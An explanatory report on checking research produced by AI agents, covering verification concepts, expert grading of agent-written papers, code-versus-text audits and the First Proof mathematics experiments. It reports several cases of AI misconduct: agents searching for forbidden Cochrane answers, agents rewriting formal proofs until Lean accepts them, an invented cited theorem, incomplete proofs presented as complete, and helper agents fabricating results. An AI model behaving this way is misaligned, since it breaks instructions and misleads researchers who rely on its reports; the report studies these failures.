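# Can research written by AI agents be trusted without checking by someone who knows the field?

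## What does it mean to verify research that an agent has written?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a terminal, a web browser or a program that checks proofs. The user often sets the goal in ordinary language, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, and the agent then plans, acts, looks at the result and plans again. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines a research agent as a system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses the next action within that stage itself. This excludes a chatbot that answers single questions while a person directs every step.

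Some of these agents write whole papers. Reviewers for an AI conference in April 2025 accepted three of four papers by "Carl", a system built by the company Autoscience Institute, without knowing that an AI had written them, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). People had contributed to the papers to varying degrees. The volume is larger in mathematics, where OpenAI released 719 AI-generated manuscripts in October 2026. About 42% of their main results came with a version that a computer can check. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, point out that human referees cannot read that much in a reasonable time. They expect agents to run software that does most of the checking.

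Besides prose, research agents produce proofs, schemas and infrastructure code. A proof is an argument that a statement must hold. For example, an agent asked to show that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n might write that n³ − n equals (n − 1)n(n + 1). This is a product of three consecutive whole numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even. Agents also work on much harder problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes solutions to two problems from the long list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system generated the arguments, and people helped to prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language.

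A schema formally describes the data that a database or file may hold. For a study of blood pressure, an agent might write one that requires every reading to have a patient number, a date and a value between 40 and 300, and that rejects a second reading for the same patient on the same day. Infrastructure code creates and runs the machines, storage and permissions the study depends on. The agent might write a file that sets up private storage for the readings, lets two named colleagues open it, and starts a computer every night to run the analysis.

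### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner and colleagues find the same three objects in every check, whatever the field. The claim is what the researcher asserts, in words, formulas or figures. The artefact is the formal theorem, schema, script or configuration file that a tool runs or checks. The verdict is what the tool reports about the artefact, such as "proof accepted" or "tests passed".

Verification involves two questions. The first is whether the verdict on the artefact is correct, meaning that the formal theorem does follow from the axioms, or that the script does compute what its code specifies. A well-tested tool is enough to establish this. The second is whether the tool checked what the researcher claimed. No tool can establish that, because it receives only the artefact, which the agent wrote.

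Suppose the blood-pressure study enrolled six patients. Four completed the treatment, with readings of 120, 124, 128 and 132. Two withdrew, with readings of 150 and 156. The paper is supposed to report the mean among patients who completed the treatment, which is 126. The agent writes a script that averages the whole pressure column, including the two patients who withdrew, and prints 135.

The script runs without an error, a test confirms that its averaging function gives the right answer on lists with a known mean, and a second script in a different statistics package also prints 135. These checks show that the script correctly calculated the mean of the six readings. But the claim was about four patients, and the script never removed the other two. Nothing in the script shows that the result is meant only for patients who finished, or that (say) a W in the table's status column marks a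 withdrawal, and a reader must know both to notice the mistake.

Something close to this happened in astronomy. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had agents reproduce a 2022 paper on old, metal-poor stars near the centre of the Milky Way. That paper put the spread of these stars around the centre at about 2.7 kiloparsecs, a kiloparsec being roughly 3,260 light years. Its text left three choices open:

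- which stars belong in the sample (three plausible options);
- whether to leave out the sky close to the plane of the galaxy (two options);
- whether to correct a small known offset in the satellite measurements from which astronomers infer distance (two options).

The team fixed all twelve combinations before running them. All ran successfully, but their answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one was near the published value.

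The original paper gave the size of the correction. The agents had extracted the number but did not connect it with the later calculation until the twelve results showed how much it mattered. Wang and colleagues think an experienced astronomer may have found the connection obvious. Their paper is a preprint that still has blanks for the names of the models and the number of runs, so nobody can yet repeat the experiment exactly, and it gives little evidence of how often agents miss such things. It does show that a successful run is no reason to prefer one of the twelve answers to another. Even the match with the published number is weak evidence, because the original team may not have made the same three choices.

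Other tools have the same limit. A statistics package returns correct estimates for the data and model it is given, and a physics simulator solves the equations that someone enters. A second tool that works on different principles can help catch errors in the first tool's verdict on an artefact, but it won't reveal that the artefact misstates the claim if the agent passed the same misreading to both tools.

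### Fidelity, and who can judge it

Fidelity is the match between claim and artefact. Eigner and colleagues distinguish fidelity to the statement from fidelity to the argument. An artefact is faithful to the statement if it establishes the claim about the same objects, under the same conditions, with "for every" and "there exists" in the same order, and with the same conclusion, including its numbers. Everything the claim names must also exist and be clearly defined. In statistics, the artefact must also match the claim's population, test, error rate and any correction for testing many things at once. The blood-pressure script does not match its claim's population. An artefact is faithful to the argument if it also follows the author's own route to the conclusion.

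A small experiment by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, shows that a formal proof can be faithful to a written statement without being faithful to its written proof. They took a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and attached a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Then they asked a chatbot to write this argument as a Lean proof. The chatbot returned a different proof, with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. That is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the inequality holds, but it would not tell an author about to publish the written proof that the proof is wrong.

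Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with the Lean code released beside it. In one estimate, the written paper needs control of m + 4 derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes the Lean result weaker. They take no position on whether the written proof is correct, but they argue that Lean's acceptance of the code doesn't show that it is. They attribute such mismatches to the way agents produce formal proofs. The agent revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and the test for success never compares the result with the original argument, so an agent can pass by replacing the argument instead of translating it.

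Sometimes fidelity cannot be judged until a person says what the claim means. Eigner and colleagues gave three mathematical tools the claim that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ, for x from zero upwards, is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, about 0.36788. Two of the tools refuted the claim when 0.37 was treated as exact and proved it when 0.37 was treated as rounded, while the third could settle neither reading. Only the person responsible for the claim can say which reading was meant, so the team's procedure includes four fixed points at which a human decides. The procedure is barely tested, since the team has run its tool stage on two claims and its later audit stage on none, but the distinction between claim and artefact does not depend on the procedure.

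Domain verification is checking by someone who knows the subject well enough to judge both the artefact and how faithfully it represents the claim. The checker must know enough of Lean, the statistics package or the configuration language to see what the artefact does, and must also know what the claim should mean in the field. A programmer with no background in clinical trials can confirm that the script averages six numbers, but judging whether six is the right number of patients requires knowledge of the trial.

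### Four questions inside "is it right?"

People who ask whether an agent's result is right may be asking any of four questions, and evidence that answers one is often useless for another.

They may want to know whether it is correct, meaning that the conclusion follows from the inputs. Tools are best at checking this, and 135 passes. Or they may want to know whether it has fidelity, meaning that it is what the researcher asked for, and 135 fails that test.

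Someone checking a result may also want to know whether it is new. In January 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system, Aristotle, formalised them in Lean. Some of the problems already had published solutions. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), number 397 was a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a broader exercise covering about 700 problems from a public database. The researchers classified 13 as addressed, of which five had solutions that seemed new and eight had earlier solutions in the literature. A proof assistant cannot check whether a problem has already been solved. That takes a literature search, and usually someone who recognises an old problem in new notation.

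The result must also be a good model of the world. Suppose the agent repairs the script and it prints 126. The figure is now correct and faithful to the claim. But the two patients who withdrew had the highest readings, so 126 could be too favorable an estimate for everyone who starts the treatment. Detecting this problem takes knowledge of why patients leave trials, or more data, rather than more testing of the script. Similarly, the study's schema may contain exactly the rule that the researcher requested, one reading per patient per day, and still lose half the data from a clinic that measures morning and evening.

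Engineers usually call this last matter validation and use "verification" more narrowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses "verification" for assessing whether a system works as specified, and groups validation with defining the system's purpose. Someone who reads that a result "has passed verification" therefore needs to know which of the four questions the checker was trying to answer.

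### How strong is the check?

Checks also differ in how strongly a pass supports a claim. Ding and colleagues rank them in eight tiers by soundness and resistance to gaming. Soundness is whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true. Resistance to gaming is whether the check prevents an agent from passing without being right.

| Tier | Check | Typical use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Proof assistant | Theorem proving | The formal statement may differ from the claim |
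| II | Executable tests | Coding agents | A pass covers only the cases tested |
| III | Physical measurement or simulator | Automated laboratories | The measurement does not test the explanation |
| IV | Grounding in cited sources | Literature reviews | A real source may not support the conclusion |
| V | Proxy scores and learned checkers | Automated experiment loops | A learned checker is itself a model, and an agent can exploit it |
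| VI | Judgement of a human expert | Work shared by people and AI | Experts can be misled |
| VII | Agreement between agents, logs | Systems of several agents | Agents that share an error agree with each other |
| VIII | A model's own opinion | AI models used as judges | Models tend to favour long answers and their own output |

The ladder ranks checks by how independent they are of the system under test, which is why a human expert is four tiers below an automatic test. A confident, well-written paper can sway a reader, but it can't affect whether a program returns the expected output. This order is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and a careful expert will often catch errors that a limited set of tests misses. A check's place on the ladder also doesn't guarantee that anyone can carry it out. Of 24 runnable systems in the survey, 83% released their code, but only 38% released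 the random seeds or execution records needed to repeat a run.

A proof reaches Tier I once someone has formalised it and a proof assistant accepts it. Until then it depends on a referee, at Tier VI, or on another model's opinion, at Tier VIII. The survey puts coding agents at Tier II, and schemas and infrastructure code belong there by the same reasoning. A researcher can load sample records and see whether the schema rejects the bad ones, or build the storage area in a test account and see whether the two colleagues can open it. How much this verifies depends on which tests the researcher chooses, since showing that the two colleagues can get in does not show that everyone else is locked out.

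These placements cover only part of each output, because the ladder grades checks and a single piece of work usually contains several claims. In Ding and colleagues' example of a formalised proof, the derivation has Tier I support, but an AI system's translation of the informal statement into a formal one has only Tier V or Tier VIII support. A schema may have Tier II support for the records it accepts, while the choice of fields depends on somebody's judgement of what the study needs. Infrastructure code may be shown to create the permissions written in the file, but a person still has to decide whether the patients' consent allows them. The survey warns that the best-checked part of an output tends to make the unchecked parts seem more credible.

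Domain verification is a fallible Tier VI check, which is a good reason to use tests wherever they can settle the question. But its fallibility doesn't justify dropping the expert when the question is fidelity, because a test is also an artefact, and someone has to establish that it tests what the researcher claimed.

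## How often does research by agents fail when experts check it?

Nobody has measured a general failure rate for research by agents. Researchers have asked experts to judge different things, from whole papers to single facts in a medical summary, and newer models have since replaced most of the models tested. Still, the results consistently show that agents now do much of the technical work of a study reliably but fail far more often when they have to decide what the evidence supports.

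### Two papers graded by people who had studied the same question

Most tests of research agents use tasks with a fixed score, such as training a small AI model faster. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent. The papers' findings were not yet online, so the agents could not look them up. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6.

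One question was whether developers can control a language model's "persona" (its stable habits of behaviour) by adjusting the model's weights one trait at a time. The other required a detector that warns when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data. Reviewers gave the persona paper a 2 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper a 1 ("strong reject"), and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

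Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected most to its reasoning. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals it tried are useless, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". The agent then recommended a detector that uses no signals from inside the model. Nguyen recognised it as either one published method or part of another, but could not tell which because the paper described it in two incompatible ways. The detector's score fell from 0.76 on artificial data to 0.60 on real data, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

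David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, thought the agent had picked its five traits by hand, and noted that the results did not extend to a larger set of ten. The measurement was also close to circular, because the agent trained a model on cheerful text and then counted cheerful words in its output to test whether it had become more cheerful. A higher count might mean only that the model had copied the vocabulary.

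A careful reader from another field could have caught some of these problems. Such a reader doesn't need to know about TabPFN to see that a few failed attempts do not prove that every attempt will fail, and anyone who asked how the agent measured a trait would notice the circular word count. But recognising the detector as somebody else's method takes knowledge of the literature. Experience also mattered in the persona paper, where the agent tried and failed to produce harmful behaviour in its test models. Africa knew that such behaviour is hard to elicit even in good conditions, and mostly blamed the agent's small, home-made training sets. An outsider could easily have taken the failure for a real negative finding.

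The agents' logs help explain the weak papers. The persona agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on one after five hours. Both agents asked other AI models for reviews, which raised many of the same objections, but neither started again. They narrowed their claims, added caveats, and finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are co-authors of the study. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead. But the team saw most of the same faults when it repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. The two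 rejections reflect agents as they were in mid-2026, and the team plans to test newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5.

These grades are much worse than those AI-written papers have received elsewhere. Reviewers accepted three papers from "Carl", for example. The difference is partly because conference reviewing is unreliable. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. Kirgis and colleagues' graders had spent months on the same questions and gave specific reasons, so their verdicts are more informative than an acceptance from a reviewer who has only a few hours.

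### How agents treat evidence

An agent can also reach the right answer through poor reasoning, which a grade for the finished paper may miss. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, therefore examined the steps that agents took. The April 2026 study covers more than 25,000 runs in eight areas of science. Its three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, are older than those Kirgis and colleagues used.

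Some of the tasks follow a known procedure, such as setting up a simulation of molecules. With guidance, the best agents got nearly all of these right. Other tasks require an agent to form a hypothesis and test it. In one, the agent must identify the metal ions in an unknown solution by adding reagents and watching what happens. In the hardest version, with 15 or more possible ions, the best agent scored below 60%.

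To study the agent's reasoning, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in 626 runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on, and mark the links between them. In 68% of runs, the agent gathered evidence that it never used. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of runs.

These figures are not error rates, although news reports have presented them as signs of failure. A run counts towards the 68% if a single observation goes unused, and this happened most often (in 82% of runs) on the procedural tasks, where agents did best. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it, so the 74% figure includes some runs in which there was nothing to correct. Three experts checked 25 of the runs and agreed with about 96% of the labels, so the labels seem fairly sound. The breakdown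 by model is less clear, because a table in the appendix shows Claude revising its hypothesis in 41% of runs and GPT-4o in 21%, while the accompanying text gives 4% and 1%.

Another experiment gives more direct evidence that agents struggle to change course. The team started agents partway through earlier runs, on tasks the agents normally solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Agents that took over near the end of a failed run recovered at most 12% of the time on the ion task and on a similar task of working out a molecule's structure. Part of the drop on the ion task may be because each run has a limited amount of solution and the earlier steps had used some of it. But the result fits the two NeurIPS experiments, where the agents kept revising papers they should have abandoned.

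Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what made some agents do better than others. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation their statistical analysis could explain, and the software around the model for 1.5%. They conclude that better software will not fix the problem. If they are right, these percentages will soon be out of date, since better models should change them.

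### Conclusions drawn from the medical literature

Medicine allows a closer comparison between agents and experts because experts have already written careful conclusions on thousands of questions. Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes systematic reviews, in which a team collects the studies on a question and weighs them by set methods. Jung, in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, describes SciConBench, a set of about 9,110 questions drawn from these reviews. An agent searches the web and answers each question in a paragraph.

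A scoring procedure, which doctors helped to validate, splits the agent's paragraph and the Cochrane conclusion into single facts. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's facts that the Cochrane conclusion supports. Recall (R) is the share of the Cochrane facts that the agent covers. The overall score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, an answer scores 0.33 if half of its facts have support and it covers a quarter of the Cochrane facts. The best agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research from 2025, scored 0.337.

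The two-thirds of its statements without support in the Cochrane conclusion were not necessarily false, because the Cochrane authors may have left out a true statement. A short answer can also be accurate and still miss most of the facts. Contradictions are more worrying. Jung's team tested three products that people already use for medical questions. At least one statement contradicted the Cochrane review in 50.8% of answers from OpenEvidence (a tool marketed to doctors), 56.3% from Google's AI Overview and 59.0% from its AI Mode.

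Some of these contradictions may be minor, and the figures would be more informative if we knew how often a second team of experts would contradict the first. Still, all three products had access to the web, where the correct conclusion was often already available. A patient would have to find and understand the review to tell which sentence in an answer was wrong.

The agents in the main test had no such access. When Jung's team first let them use the whole web, the agents searched for the Cochrane reviews, even though their instructions forbade it. The team then blocked those pages and others that gave away the answer, and all the scores fell.

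### Faults that a finished paper hides

An agent that finds the answer online gets a score that reveals little about its ability to weigh evidence. This is a case of data leakage, one of four faults that Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found in systems that automate research. The other three are a poorly chosen benchmark, a misused metric and selection of results after the fact. Suppose an agent writes a program to predict which patients will drop out of a blood-pressure trial. Its paper could look sound and still have any of the four:

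- The agent tests the program on patients whose outcomes it also used in training, so the program can remember them instead of predicting.
- It tests the program only at a clinic where dropouts are unusually easy to predict.
- It reports accuracy when only 5 patients in 100 drop out. A program that always predicts "will stay" is then 95% accurate and finds nobody.
- It tries many versions and reports the best. If an agent runs 20 independent analyses of pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

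A reader who knows the field may notice an odd choice of benchmark or metric, because both appear in the paper. Leaked data usually shows up only in the code. A reader can't detect selection without a record of everything the agent tried.

Fa and Culjak (2026) showed how easily selection can happen in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*. They gave two agents the same American health survey from 2017–2018 and told both to make only choices that an epidemiologist could defend. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. The first agent reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood serum (p = 0.0006). The second found no significant association (p = 0.855).

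These results conflict less than they seem to. The first estimate equals a fall of 0.0045 points per nanomole, which is just inside the second agent's 95% confidence interval, from a fall of 0.0050 to a rise of 0.0060. The effect is also tiny on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. But the two analyses would still produce opposite headlines, and a reader who saw only one analysis would not know what its agent had been told to find.

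Agents do not always select results in this way. Africa suspected from reading the persona paper that the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. Kirgis and colleagues, who also had the logs and code, found no experiments that the agents had hidden or misreported. They saw the agents drop attractive claims when tests contradicted those claims.

Code can also differ from the text that describes it, as with the script that averaged six patients when the claim was about four. For *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for such mismatches in the output of AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve AI models. AutoSOTA had released 188 repositories, each containing code, results and a written report. The team could not check 92 of them, usually because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Three team members audited the other 96, using AI models to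 suggest possible faults, and found at least one inconsistency in 28 of these, or 29%.

| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| The code uses a substantially different method from the one described | 10 |
| Test data or answers leak into training or tuning | 7 |
| The code lacks the reported settings or fixes them at other values | 4 |
| A described component is missing | 4 |
| A component exists but the program never uses it | 1 |
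| Someone or something typed in a result instead of computing it | 1 |
| The code uses invented data or a small part of the claimed dataset | 0 |
| Other, such as missing software or undocumented settings | 6 |

Outright invention was rare. In a more typical case, according to the write-up, an agent had improved estimates of a treatment's effect by adding each person's "propensity", the estimated probability of receiving the treatment. But the code used a different technique, an S-learner, which fits a single model to treated and untreated people together. The code ran without errors, so only someone who could read it and knew both techniques would have noticed the mismatch.

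The team also re-ran the experiments and reproduced the reported numbers in 33 of the 96 repositories. In eight of those 33, the code was inconsistent with the text, so only 25 repositories passed both checks. Anyone who accepted a paper because its numbers were reproducible would have been wrong about its method in roughly a quarter of cases.

The team did not reproduce the numbers from the other 63 repositories, but many of these numbers may be correct. One repository listed an image-quality score of 32.24, and the re-run reached only 30.66. However, the full experiment could not run because the file that should have held the trained model contained a web page. All 96 repositories come from one system, and from the half of its output that people could check, so the 29% may not apply to other agents.

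Many systems do not release enough for this kind of audit. Most of the 24 that Ding and colleagues surveyed release their code, which an auditor can check for leaks and mismatches, but not the seeds or execution records needed to compare a new run with the original. Only 38% report any method for checking that their results are new, though this figure is less certain because the survey's two coders agreed less often about novelty than about released files. Nine of the systems can use the results of one experiment to choose the next without a person. Only one of these had outside validation for the results it acted on, and that system predates agents built on language models.

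### Where agents succeed

Agents did well at other parts of the same experiments. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the engineering. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would run into errors they could not resolve.

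The literature reviews impressed the original authors, and Africa thought one result in the persona paper was significant. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training a model only on the style of such answers did not have this effect. The team also found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported a result. In each case, the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught the problem before it reached the final paper.

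Results are better still on tasks with a clear test of success. Members of the same team had earlier given Claude Opus 4.6 a similar set-up, and the agent built and released an iPhone app on its own. Related work found that agents can now reproduce published computational research far better than two years ago. Kirgis and colleagues also cite experiments from 2026 in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. AI companies ran and reported those experiments, so outside experts still need to check them.

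## What must a reader know to check a proof written in ordinary mathematical language?

Mathematicians write most proofs in a mixture of prose and formulas that no program can run, so someone has to follow the reasoning. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how specialists did this for AI-written proofs. In June 2026, the First Proof project gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, and 30 specialists agreed to referee the answers. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were "harnesses", programs that call existing models many times and combine the results: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, Moonshot from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton.

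### How a specialist reads a proof

Specialists start by checking that the statement is the one they wanted proved, which requires knowing how the field defines each term. One First Proof problem was to prove that certain algebras are "properly proximal". Momus made up a definition and cited a paper that predates the general definition, so the rest of the proof was about a different property. A reader who didn't know the term would have had no reason to question the definition.

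Next they look for the difficult step. Most proofs are mostly routine, with one or two places where they could really fail, and people learn to recognise these places by working on similar problems. The mathematicians who contributed problems to First Proof had to describe the difficulty in advance. For a problem about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independent vectors), Sam Payne and Jidong Wang listed three steps: seeing that the answer is yes, constructing a certain map, and verifying that the map is well defined. They gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of managing the first two steps, and a 40–50% chance of a clear and correct verification. ChatGPT's solution was readable, but most of it covered easy material, and the crucial step got one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. None of the four systems' solutions to this problem passed.

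Specialists also test claims on small or extreme cases, which may take only school algebra. For example, the wrong proof that Bastounis and colleagues gave to a chatbot factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the original expression is 1 but the product is −1, so the factorisation is wrong.

A First Proof referee found an error in Momus's answer in much the same way, on a problem about mapping one four-dimensional box onto another. If both boxes grow by a factor c, the left sides of two inequalities in the answer grow by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵. Such an inequality may hold for one pair of boxes, but it will fail once the boxes are large or small enough. In the correct theorem, both sides of each inequality grow by the same factor. For example, one inequality compares R₁R₂R₃R₄ with S₁S₂^(1/2)S₃^(3/2)S₄, where the letters are side lengths, and the exponents on each side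 add up to 4. The arithmetic is easy, but the reader has to know that scaling both boxes by the same factor doesn't affect the problem's other conditions.

A reader cannot settle every claim by trying small cases. Another problem concerned a set of coins whose weights add up to 1, each landing heads with probability p. For which p is the total weight of the heads at least p with probability at least p? Three equal coins rule out p = 0.4, because at least two must land heads, and the chance of that is 3(0.4)²(0.6) + (0.4)³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4. Momus conjectured that the only values that always work are 0 and fractions of the form 1/k. No quick trial refutes this. The contributors' own solution refutes it by showing that every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ works, but it relies on a link to an almost 40-year-old conjecture from another part of mathematics.

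Any theorem that the proof cites must exist, and its conditions must hold where the proof uses it. Anyone who can open the cited paper can check whether the theorem is there. On the box problem, ChatGPT attributed a "Quoted Theorem" to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such statement, and the invented theorem was essentially the result that ChatGPT had to prove.

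Checking that a theorem's conditions are met takes more knowledge. Richard Schwartz's theorem on Möbius bands is real, but it concerns paper that bends without stretching, and Momus applied it to a problem in which the maps do stretch. A specialist may also notice that a cited result is implausibly strong. In the coin problem, ChatGPT attributed a lemma (a smaller result used on the way to the main one) to the literature. The referees saw that even a slightly weaker version of the lemma would prove a form of a conjecture that is still open.

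Finally, the reader asks where the proof uses each condition in the statement. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but at x = −2 it equals −9. A proof that never used the condition on x would also apply at x = −2, so it must contain an error. Some theorems hold more widely than stated, so an unused condition isn't always a sign of error. To tell whether it is, the reader needs to know examples where the conclusion fails without the condition.

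### A real error, step by step

ChatGPT made a subtler mistake on a problem in probability. The problem's equation can describe an elastic string, pinned at both ends, that is constantly shaken by random noise and gets a push wherever its height is zero. An "invariant measure" is a probability distribution over the string's possible shapes such that, if the starting shape is drawn from it, the shape at any later time has the same distribution. The task was to prove or disprove that the equation has at most one invariant measure.

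ChatGPT claimed a complete proof that there is only one invariant measure. It correctly showed that an invariant measure μ exists. Its argument for uniqueness depended on "absolute continuity", which means that if μ gives a set of shapes probability zero, then a string that starts from shape x also has probability zero of being in that set later.

To see how this helps, suppose that ν is another invariant measure, and write R(x, A) for the probability that a string starting from x is in the set A at a randomly chosen later time. Since ν does not change with time,

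ν(A) = ∫ R(x, A) dν(x)

If μ(A) = 0 and absolute continuity holds for every starting shape x, then R(x, A) is zero for every x, and so ν(A) is zero too. So ν puts no probability where μ puts none. If a separate proof shows that μ does not split into smaller invariant parts, then ν and μ are the same.

But the theorem that ChatGPT cited gives absolute continuity only for *almost* every x, which allows exceptional shapes as long as their total probability under μ is zero. The second measure ν might put all its probability on those shapes, and then the integral need not be zero.

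A much simpler system shows that absolute continuity for almost every starting point does not imply a unique invariant measure. In this system, a particle sits in one of two rooms and never moves. "Always in room A" is an invariant measure, and absolute continuity holds for almost every starting point because this measure gives room B probability zero. But "always in room B" is also invariant, so the invariant measure is not unique.

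A mathematician trained in probability could follow this explanation without having studied the string equation. Finding the error is harder, because the reader has to open the cited theorem, notice the missing "almost", and know that it matters. ChatGPT did point to the right place to look by calling absolute continuity at every point the "key point". Abouzaid and colleagues thought that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate, and all three referees recommended rejection.

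The missing work was substantial. The contributors took four to five weeks to solve the problem, and had warned that the push at zero is too irregular for the classical methods. ProofCouncil did solve it, by first proving an estimate that controls the push and then using that estimate to establish the absolute continuity it needed. The referees rated its proof essentially flawless and found the approach new.

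### Why proofs by agents are hard to check

Clear and confident writing in a proof is some evidence that a human author understands the subject, but it is much weaker evidence when the author is an AI system. ChatGPT's matroid solution read well but lacked its most important step. Moonshot's proof of a result about lattices was complete, but one referee found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Moonshot's answer to a topology problem was also correct, though a referee ranked it the worst written of the four.

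The mistakes also turn up in unexpected places. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models that cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. The mathematician Daniel Litt contrasts this with students, who make errors but are "definitely not trying to make errors". This is a problem whether or not a model intends to deceive. The First Proof referees repeatedly found proofs that worked out routine steps in meticulous detail but only briefly asserted the hardest step. A reader who checks only a few passages will probably pick routine ones and find them correct.

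An agent's assessment of its own work is useful only when it reports failure. In at least five of the 19 rejected solutions, the system stated that its proof was incomplete. None of the five came from ChatGPT, whose prompt told it not to return until it had a complete proof. That instruction may have encouraged it to present incomplete proofs as complete.

A proof takes longer to check when it doesn't cite its sources. ProofCouncil's answer to the Möbius band problem followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places and reused its labels without citing it. A reader who knows the paper can compare the two arguments and focus on what changed. A reader who doesn't know it has to check the whole argument and may credit the agent with Schwartz's ideas.

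Checking also costs much more than writing. In the project's third batch, in October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered all ten problems for $36 in total. First Proof (2026) reported that thirty expert reviewers met for two days to grade the five systems that took part. Repairs can take even longer. One referee in June estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix a single proof whose approach was correct.

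### How many proofs stand up

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. This February 2026 batch was an informal experiment that anyone could try, and nobody formally graded the attempts. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and that two were correct.

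OpenAI also tried the problems with an unreleased model and some human supervision. Its chief scientist said that at least six of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI lowered the number to at least five after experts found a mistake in one of the six. Litt estimated that all the models together had solved about eight problems and produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

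For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves so that nobody could help with the mathematics. They admitted only publicly available models. Two or three specialists graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if they rated it "essentially flawless" or in need of "minor revisions". If a solution contained an actual error, "minor" meant that the referee would trust a specialist to correct it without further review. Of 39 solutions, five were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, three needed major revisions, and 19 were rejected.

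First Proof's third batch used new problems and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (*Third Batch*, 2026). It also introduced negative marks, so a system could score higher by giving no answer than by giving a wrong one.

| Batch | System | Problems solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Public models, tested informally | 2 |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June 2026 | ProofCouncil | 6 (no answer on one) |
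| June 2026 | Moonshot | 5 |
| June 2026 | Momus | 1 (technical faults during the run) |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| October 2026 | MerLean, a harness using GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| October 2026 | Siege, using Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (no answer on five) |
| October 2026 | Humanize, using the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 |

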